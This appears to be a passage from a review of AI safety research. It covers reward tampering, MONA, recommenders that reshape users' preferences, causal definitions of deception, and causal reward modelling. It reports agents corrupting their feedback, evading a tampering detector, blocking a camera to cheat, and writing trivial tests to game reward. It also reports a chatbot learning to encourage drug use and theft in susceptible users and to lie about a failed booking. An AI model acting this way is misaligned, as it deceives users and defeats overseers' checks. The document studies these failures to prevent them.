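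The assumption about corruption is strong, and Uesato and colleagues say it will often fail in reality. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average rating is $10p$ for tampering and 1 for working, so the agent learns to tamper if $p$ is above 0.1 and to stop if it is below. This fits their conjecture that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough.

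The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. A neural network trained on the true rewards gave the feedback in place of a person. It rated actions by how much they helped collect apples and did not penalise tampering as such.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
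|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. These are averages over only two training runs per method, but the tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every method except ordinary reinforcement learning.

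The detector failed even though, in an earlier test on an ordinary agent it had not seen before, it missed none of the episodes with tampering. The agent trained against it found a way of moving the blocks that the detector did not recognise, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. *MONA* compares training against an imperfect monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria.

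Decoupled approval would be harder to use with human raters. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, and a rater would have to judge actions that the agent never took.

### Optimising one step at a time

Most of the reduction in tampering came from plain approval, without decoupling. The approval agent tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. It never went looking for them, because it gained nothing from rewards beyond the next rating. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which a Google DeepMind team published in 2025, relies on this effect.

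In state $s_i$, an ordinary agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

A MONA agent instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. The recommender from the first section that earns predicted clicks is a special case, with a prediction and no reward from real clicks.

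In the causal influence diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward $r_j$ is something the agent maximises, and a path leads to it from the current action:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

In the diagram for MONA, the later states and rewards are still there, but the current decision does not maximise them. The only paths to something it maximises are

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \quad \text{and} \quad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A$$

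In the diagrams, $s_i$ is the state that $a_i$ leads to, although in the formulas it is the state in which the agent acts. The main theorem follows from the path criterion for control incentives. Under MONA, an agent choosing $a_i$ can have control incentives on only three things: the resulting state $s_i$ and the two parts of its reward, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. It has no control incentives on the later states $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ or rewards $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it can have control incentives on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. Because a path shows only that an incentive is possible, the theorem is conclusive only about the incentives the MONA agent lacks.

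MONA therefore cuts every path that runs through later states, and it needs no default action. How well the agent performs depends on the overseer's forecast. The agent is provably optimal if the forecast equals the return an optimal policy would go on to earn. If the forecast equals the return some expert would go on to earn, the agent provably does at least as well as that expert.

### Tests that are too easy and a blocked camera

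In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass those tests. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the fraction of the first model's tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told the first model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

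Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that they had not written.

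The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn only one point. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole.

Suppose the honest route takes 5 steps and the dishonest one takes 15. They earn 0.95 and 1.85, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera. For the MONA agent, the researchers calculated approval from the return that a policy pushing in a single box would earn from the next state. A step along the honest route leaves 4 steps to go, so it scores $-0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95$. If a step towards blocking the camera leaves 6 steps to go, it scores $-0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93$. The agent takes the honest route because the calculation doesn't include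 the second point.

The researchers also ran this experiment with neural-network agents. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from their released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped the cheating in agents that began with a policy of always cheating, so its success does not depend on the agent never discovering the trick.

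Agents that look a few steps ahead fall between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In Camera Dropbox, those that looked further ahead cheated more often, but they also coped better with noisy approval. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon let the agent do its task well without cheating. The safe horizon was longer when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A designer would not normally know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so she would have to guess low.

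In the third experiment, on simulated loan applications, the model was supposed to disregard the applicant's nationality. Its decisions depended on nationality after ordinary reinforcement learning, but not after training with MONA.

### Where the approval comes from

The theorem assumes that approval is a forecast. To test what happens when it isn't, the researchers had a frozen model complete the loan task after the agent's first step and used the result as the approval for that step. The agent learned to influence the frozen model's decision, and nationality affected the outcome again. In the diagram, this kind of approval restores a path from the agent's action through later events to its reward.

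*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. This is also the most restrictive, since she may recognise a good plan that she could not carry out. The researchers expect that she should often forecast how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. Methods that depend more on outcomes include consulting a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, and running simulations. At the far end, she observes what happens and gives the resulting reward as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

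The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. An agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It does show that a MONA agent with a weak overseer can fail at the task most of the time.

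### What MONA gives up

The most obvious drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move low approval, and a MONA agent would not have learned it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so MONA would have brought no benefit to make up for this loss. MONA makes more sense when an incomprehensible plan with a high score might be a disaster. In 2025 the researchers thought that monitoring and fixing bad behaviour was usually enough for the systems of the time, and recommended MONA only for special cases, such as a safety property for which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

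MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking in a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. The designer can shorten the steps so that the overseer can judge each one, but a capable agent may be able to do a lot of damage even in a short step. The theorem also doesn't cover goals that a model picked up elsewhere, such as in earlier training, because MONA only stops the stage of training it is applied to from rewarding multi-step tricks.

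The agent still has an incentive to influence $r_i^A$ by making its action look more useful than it is. The researchers suggest letting it explain each action before the overseer decides, but concede that this may make single-step reward hacking more likely. The apple experiment gives some idea of the risk. Its plain approval agent, which also maximised far-sighted approval one step at a time, corrupted its feedback whenever it could, which was in 18 per cent of episodes. Decoupling reduced this to the accidental rate, but only because moving the blocks distorted the ratings of all actions in much the same way. A persuasive argument for one action raises only that action's rating, and decoupled approval handles this case worst.

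## Can influence on people's opinions and beliefs be left out of the reward?

A recommender or chatbot that learns from its users' reactions might gain by misleading what may be millions of people, rather than the single overseer whose approval an agent might work for. Researchers have tested whether a path-specific objective can stop such systems from gaining by changing users' preferences, but mainly in simulations, where they can calculate what those preferences would otherwise have been.

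### A recommender with predictable users

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simulation where both are possible. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each step runs as follows:

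1. The simulation draws a user, and the more loyal a type is, the more often it appears.
2. A small neural network predicts what she will click on and picks an article for the top position.
3. She clicks on an article according to her type's interests.
4. Her type becomes more or less loyal, depending on how much the top article interests it.
5. Her type becomes more interested in the topic of the top article.

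If $x$ is the user's type, $\hat y$ the top article, $g$ loyalty and $W$ interest, the last two rules are

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\, W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

The simulation then rescales the type's interests, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. Rule 5 is a crude version of the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

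The network learns only from its error on the current click, so it gets no credit for making later users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, because it exists but the learner doesn't respond to it. They then used population-based training, a common way of tuning neural networks, to train 20 networks side by side, each with its own copy of the user population. Every ten steps, they overwrote the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A network whose users have become predictable scores well and gets copied, so the selection step responds to the incentive even though the individual networks don't.

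With selection, the networks became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among networks more than 60 per cent accurate, those under selection had changed their users more than equally accurate networks without selection.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which every network moves to the next copy of the population at each step. If a network makes its users more predictable, a competing network gets those users next. They first tried this in a much simpler game, where cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that maximises only its current reward should never cooperate, but selection led many agents to do so. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with only ten agents and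 selection at every step.

Adding context swapping to selection in the recommender made no significant difference to how much the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the user populations diverge, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that each network eventually returns to users it has met before, so swapping weakens the incentive to change them but doesn't remove it.

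### Taking preferences out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with 20 copies of the population, 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. In their version, a network makes ten recommendations per step and earns a point for each click. They treated users' interests as delicate but permitted influence on loyalty, since a recommender may fairly win it by giving good service.

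They applied the objective to the source of the incentive, the score used to choose which networks to copy. The new score was how well a network would have done if its users' interests had followed a default. They tried the three defaults described earlier, based on initial interests, random recommendations and a simple growth rule.

All three reduced the change in interests by similar amounts by the end of training, with random recommendations doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as without the objective. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate, and interests ended up changing more.

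However, users' interests drifted under every method, even when the recommender chose topics at random and learned nothing, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it changes her interests faster than a random one, whether or not the change counts toward its reward. The objective slowed the drift, but a designer who wanted users' interests to stay the same would need something else as well.

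The test also favoured the method. The users' interests were a table of numbers with a known update rule, so the researchers could calculate the default exactly. They measured only how much the interests changed, not whether users were better off, since they do not claim to know which preferences a user ought to have.

Permitting the route through loyalty also has a drawback. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away the users it predicts badly. In their runs, the user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The path-specific objective leaves the incentive to drive users away in place. Excluding loyalty as well would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the incentive to keep users with good service.

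### Deception

A recommender can change what people like without telling them anything false. For cases where an agent gains from a false belief, Ward, Everitt and two co-authors proposed a causal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research collective to which both belong, the paper illustrates the definition with experiments on reinforcement-learning agents and language models. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

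- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
- S does not believe it.

As before, S intends to bring about T's decision if S would have had no reason to act as it did had that decision been guaranteed anyway. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. Researchers can therefore test for deception without looking inside either agent.

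In the bluffing game from the earlier section, a weak player defends and its opponent holds back. The opponent would have attacked if it had seen that the player was weak, so it falsely believes that the player is strong. The player intends this, because a weak player would rather retreat if the opponent were certain to hold back. The player doesn't believe that it is strong, since it defends either way. So it deceives its opponent without making a statement.

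The first condition requires a path in the causal diagram from S's action through T's decision to S's reward, as with any intended outcome. If training cuts this path, S cannot deceive T in the sense defined, whatever it learns to do. S may still leave T with false beliefs as a by-product. For example, a recommender that promotes the funniest videos might spread a false rumour because the videos that repeat it are funny. If the recommender gains nothing from people believing the rumour, the definition doesn't count this as deception.

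Cutting the path also removes the reward for honest influence. In the hidden-number game described earlier, lying would benefit the player only one time in ten, but the player lost the reward for its honest reports too. Shielding, which Sahbane and colleagues preferred, avoids this problem. However, it checks every possible situation in the game, which would be impractical in a large environment, and it has to start from a policy already known to be safe.

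### Whose preferences should count?

People's preferences may change even if an agent has nothing to gain by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences the agent should serve in that case. They write $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in condition $\theta$ has the reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$.

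A recommender that maximises clicks judges each moment by the user as she is at that moment, so its objective is

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. It maximises his total reward, scoring each step by his preferences at the time. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first is worth −100 to him, while being left alone is worth 10 per step. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward could be higher after the change,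 changing her preferences earns more under this objective once the agent plans far enough ahead.

They compare eight objectives. Two of them correspond closely to path-specific objectives with different defaults. "Initial reward" judges everything by the preferences the person started with. "Natural shifts", the group in which they place the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues, uses the preferences she would have had if the system had done nothing:

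$$\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no action})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The table shows what seven of the objectives recommend in four examples. It omits the eighth because its results depend on which preferences the designer thinks are correct. Derek, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. Clickbait attracts a reader today but makes her trust the site less. Diana is tired and on the couch, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise.

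| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows it only at the last step | Nudges her |
| Those at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Shows news | Nudges her |
| Those at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows it | Leaves her alone |
| Those she would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows it | Leaves her alone |
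| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows it until she loses trust | Leaves her alone |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their course unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |
| All of them, if each prefers the result to inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |

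Under the two objectives in the last rows, the agent avoids conversions, misery and clickbait, but only because it does nothing in all four cases and leaves the site showing ordinary news, its default. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they consider either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

Path-specific objectives give the right result for Bob but fail for Derek and in the clickbait example. Neither failure involves an incentive to change anyone's preferences. The system pushes Derek into poetry because his original self wants it, and his misery is a by-product that the objective ignores. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence because their definition, like the impact incentive described earlier, includes by-products. Derek still gets −10 at every step from a life he no longer wants, although a defender of path-specific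 objectives could fairly reply that the method was meant only to remove the control incentive.

Clickbait is a harder case for the method. If the agent plans several steps ahead, ordinary reinforcement learning discourages clickbait, because a reader who loses trust clicks less later. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. A path-specific objective that holds the reader's trust fixed removes that deterrent. The designer can restore it by permitting the causal path through trust, much as Farquhar and colleagues permitted the one through loyalty, but she must first notice that trust and taste need different treatment.

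### A user who wants to change

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. While she is tired, a nudge is worth −100 to her and being left alone is worth 10. Once she has exercised, she values nudges at 100, even those given when she is tired. Any formula that uses only these numbers must treat Diana and Bob alike, so the agent either leaves Diana alone or turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that any difference between the two cases lies outside the mathematics, so the designer has to supply it. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

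Fixing preferences at their starting values works better for someone who already wants to change. If Diana, while tired, would welcome a nudge, her starting preferences give it a positive value and the trainer nudges her. But the trainer gets no reward for making her like exercise. If she would welcome two kinds of nudge equally, but only one would give her a lasting taste for exercise, the trainer has no reason to choose that one, although a tutor or therapist needs to make this distinction.

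A designer who fixes the preferences used in the reward also has to choose which point in time they come from. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the reward uses her initial preferences, the assistant refuses. If it uses her current preferences, updated at every step, the assistant orders the food. In both cases, the assistant gets no extra reward for soothing her health worries to make her easier to please, as an assistant that maximised her future satisfaction might do.

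Using the initial preferences risks what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, because the assistant holds Alice to her first request even if she has changed her mind for good reasons. Updating the default avoids this, but then the assistant cannot honour a promise that Alice asked it to keep even if she later objected. Updating also doesn't undo past influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system next records his preferences, he will ask for more conspiracy theories and the system will provide them.

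These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the designer knows every $R_\theta$ and how it changes. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' approval

Companies have reason to train chatbots directly on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A second language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. Llama had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal,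 and to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error.

In one version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not change, so a developer relying on these tests would have missed the problem.

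Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so planning one step at a time would not have prevented most of the harmful behaviour.

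Whether a path-specific objective would help depends on how the model gets a thumbs up. The lie about the booking works by giving the user a false belief. If the reward were instead calculated from the belief she would have had after an honest error message, the model would gain nothing by lying. But the drug user already wants to take drugs and likes to hear that this is fine. The model doesn't have to change his mind to get a good rating, so an objective that holds his opinions fixed still rewards the encouragement. The same is true of flattery in general, because it appeals to an opinion the person already has.

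In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the raters' preferences rather than to errors in learning them. The paper derives a correction to the reward and proves that it is optimal under idealised assumptions, but doesn't test it.

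Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) find in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that raters have a weak preference for agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one widely used dataset, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But for moral claims that the graders judged invalid, it was 23.4 points in the second dataset and −2.3 in the third, so the choice of raters and instructions can matter a great deal.

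They also measured how often models agreed when they should have objected. Training a small model with an automated judge that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness raised this rate by 2.95 points, compared with a judge that played those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before her question raised it by 6.97 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. In that case, the user's views affect the model's answer, whereas a path-specific objective is designed to address the model's influence on the user's views.

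None of these three studies tried a path-specific objective, and no one seems to have published a test of one against manipulation by a language model of this size. Williams and colleagues doubt that this or any similar proposal would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. Their simulated users would at least allow a first test. Experimenters could give a simulated user the belief that an honest reply would have produced, show it the chatbot's actual reply, and train the chatbot on the resulting rating.

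## Can a causal diagram stop a learned reward from crediting superficial features?

When a chatbot learns from people's comparisons of answers, its reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. Even if nobody manipulates anyone, this reward model may credit answers for being long when the raters chose them for being informative. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with a causal diagram of an answer's features.

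### Why length earns reward

For each prompt $x$, call the answer that the rater chose $y^w$ and the other one $y^l$. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the winner wins:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all comparisons.

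This loss depends on which answer won but not on why. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time, because longer answers tend to contain more of what raters want. A reward model whose only input was length would minimise the loss by scoring the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. A real reward model's input includes much more than length, but the model can still learn to give some credit for length itself, and the chatbot can then raise its reward by padding its answers.

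The 60 per cent is realistic. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite figures showing that the longer answer wins 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in open datasets. They also tested their own reward model on a benchmark that varies length and formatting separately from correctness. The model picked the better answer 87.6 per cent of the time when that answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, and 70.6 per cent of the time when the styles matched. When the worse answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy fell below chance, to 42.4 per cent.

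The raters may share the bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they unconsciously associate length with quality. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, also lists confident tone as a superficial feature but gives no measurements. There is much less evidence on tone than on length.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried to remove the correlation between length and reward by balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, but a strong correlation remained on one dataset. Few of the fixes it tested reduced the correlation while keeping the reward model accurate.

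### The arrow to remove

The causal papers divide an answer's features into those that matter, $z^c$, and those that don't, $z^{nc}$. An ordinary reward model lets both affect the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$(x,y) \to z^c \to \hat r, \qquad (x,y) \to z^{nc} \to \hat r$$

The aim is to remove the arrow from $z^{nc}$ to $\hat r$, so that changing only an answer's length or layout does not change its score. This is difficult because the reward model is not given a list of which features are superficial.

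### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to learn the division during training. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector $h$. Their method, CausalRM, converts $h$ into two shorter vectors, with 128 numbers for $z^c$ and 512 for $z^{nc}$, and calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone. The main network minimises

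$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights and the terms do the following:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the comparison loss above, using rewards calculated from $z^c$.
- $\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises $z^c$ for carrying information, which encourages it to drop whatever it doesn't need.
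- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding $h$ from both vectors together, so that information dropped from $z^c$ has to go into $z^{nc}$.
- $\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}}$ limits the information in $z^{nc}$ in the same way.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of a second predictor, which tries to guess the rater's choice from $z^{nc}$. The predictor learns to reduce this error while the main network learns to increase it, which drives anything useful for the guess out of $z^{nc}$.

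Yang and colleagues trained one version on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and another on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared their method with a standard reward model, with GoalRM, which trains the representation to reflect progress towards a goal, and with InfoRM, which compresses the representation without splitting it. The table shows how often each picked the right answer on held-out data from the training source and on other datasets.

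| Accuracy (%) | Maths, same source | Maths, other datasets | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 |

CausalRM's gains over the standard reward model were modest, between 1.7 and 2.6 points, and it did slightly worse on three of the 13 individual benchmarks. The effect was larger on the models trained with these rewards: the one trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 per cent of the maths problems from the same source, compared with 67.8 per cent for the one trained with the standard reward model.

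Two further experiments test the missing arrow more directly. In the first, Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct maths solutions with a wrong one and changed nothing else. CausalRM gave the altered solution a lower score in 86 per cent of cases, and the standard model did so in 65 per cent. In the second, they added a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of the winning answers and 20 per cent of the losing ones in the dialogue training data, then added it to winners and losers equally often in the test data. On data from the same source, the standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. They call this a test of sycophancy, but it involves only a phrase, not agreement with a user's opinions.

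The loss doesn't clearly explain why the second test came out so well. The opening phrase predicts the rater's choice, so the adversarial term should push it out of $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction term favours keeping it somewhere, and the only other place is $z^c$, where it would affect the reward. None of the five terms marks the phrase as superficial. Yang and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can recover the relevant features, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which only the superficial features change, and a $z^c$ whose distribution is the same in all of them. Their training procedure uses a single pool of comparisons and has no term that enforces that invariance. The results are evidence that the method works on these biases, but the diagram doesn't fully explain why.

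### Checking the answer against the question

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from a different diagram:

$$X \to W \to Y \leftarrow Z$$

The prompt $X$ contains an intention $W$. The answer $Y$ depends on $W$ and on superficial features $Z$, which are assumed to be independent of $X$. The goal is to make the reward depend more on $W$. Since $W$ can't be observed, the method measures how well the prompt can be reconstructed from the answer.

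To do this, they collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. The four answers presumably share the intention but differ in style, so stylistic differences should average out. A linear decoder learned to predict the prompt's representation $x$ from a list $u$ of the answer's most active features. The reconstruction error

$$s = \lVert Lu + b - x \rVert^2$$

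is low if the answer is on topic. The reward model then trains on the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big((r_w - r_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the winner already leads by 1. Ordinary training would push the two scores further apart with a force of $1 - \sigma(1) \approx 0.27$. If the winner is also more on topic, so that the extra term is −1, the force rises to 0.5. If the winner is less on topic and the term is +1, it falls to 0.12. Comparisons in which the rater chose the less relevant answer therefore count for less.

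The decoder picked an original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 per cent of cases. But it picked the rater's choice over the rejected answer in only 48.7 per cent, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the score adds something the raters' choices don't contain.

They trained reward models on 70,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They compared their method with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data. For their own method, they reported results with the best-performing value of $k$.

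| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Ordinary | RRM | With the on-topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter model, overall | 72.46 | 75.51 | 74.54 |
| 9-billion-parameter model, overall | 83.22 | 85.93 | 86.83 |
| 9-billion, reasoning only | 82.88 | 91.40 | 89.87 |
| 9-billion, safety only | 89.73 | 80.95 | 88.24 |

Safety accuracy fell because a refusal looks off topic. If someone asks how to make a weapon, the answer that best matches their intention is one the chatbot shouldn't give. Lu and colleagues switch off the correction for the most extreme 7 per cent of comparisons, which only partly solves the problem. They also note that the score may favour answers that are on topic but false.

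By their own derivation, the new reward equals the ordinary reward minus $ks$. The method therefore strengthens the arrow from relevance to reward but leaves the arrow from length in place, so any credit for length in the ordinary reward remains. It did reduce length bias in practice. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model gave the higher reward to one of the two lengths in about 75 per cent of pairs, while the new model was split almost evenly.

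### Rewriting the answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing information through new training examples. A language model identifies which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. The rewrites approximate counterfactuals, since each is meant to change one quality and keep the rest.

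To discourage credit for everything else, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Two answers about photosynthesis, one long and one short, are equally useless to someone asking about her tax return, so the difference in length should earn nothing. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

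which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. (In the paper's combined formula this term has the wrong sign, which would push tied answers apart.)

On a 9-billion-parameter model, average RewardBench accuracy rose from 79.14 per cent to 85.46, compared with 83.46 for RRM. Safety accuracy rose from 69.30 to 84.05, whereas it fell under Lu and colleagues' method. The two groups used different training data, so the totals don't show which method is better. But unlike a measure of topical relevance, a rewritten answer can teach the reward model that a refusal is good. *DynaCF* (2026) instead uses rewrites to strip formatting, verbosity and tone from the winning answer, then measures how much the score changes.

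### An unbiased score that rewards manipulation

All these methods cut causal paths from an answer's features to its score, whereas a path-specific objective cuts paths from an action's consequences in the world to the agent's return. A reward model could therefore pass every test above and still teach a chatbot to manipulate people.

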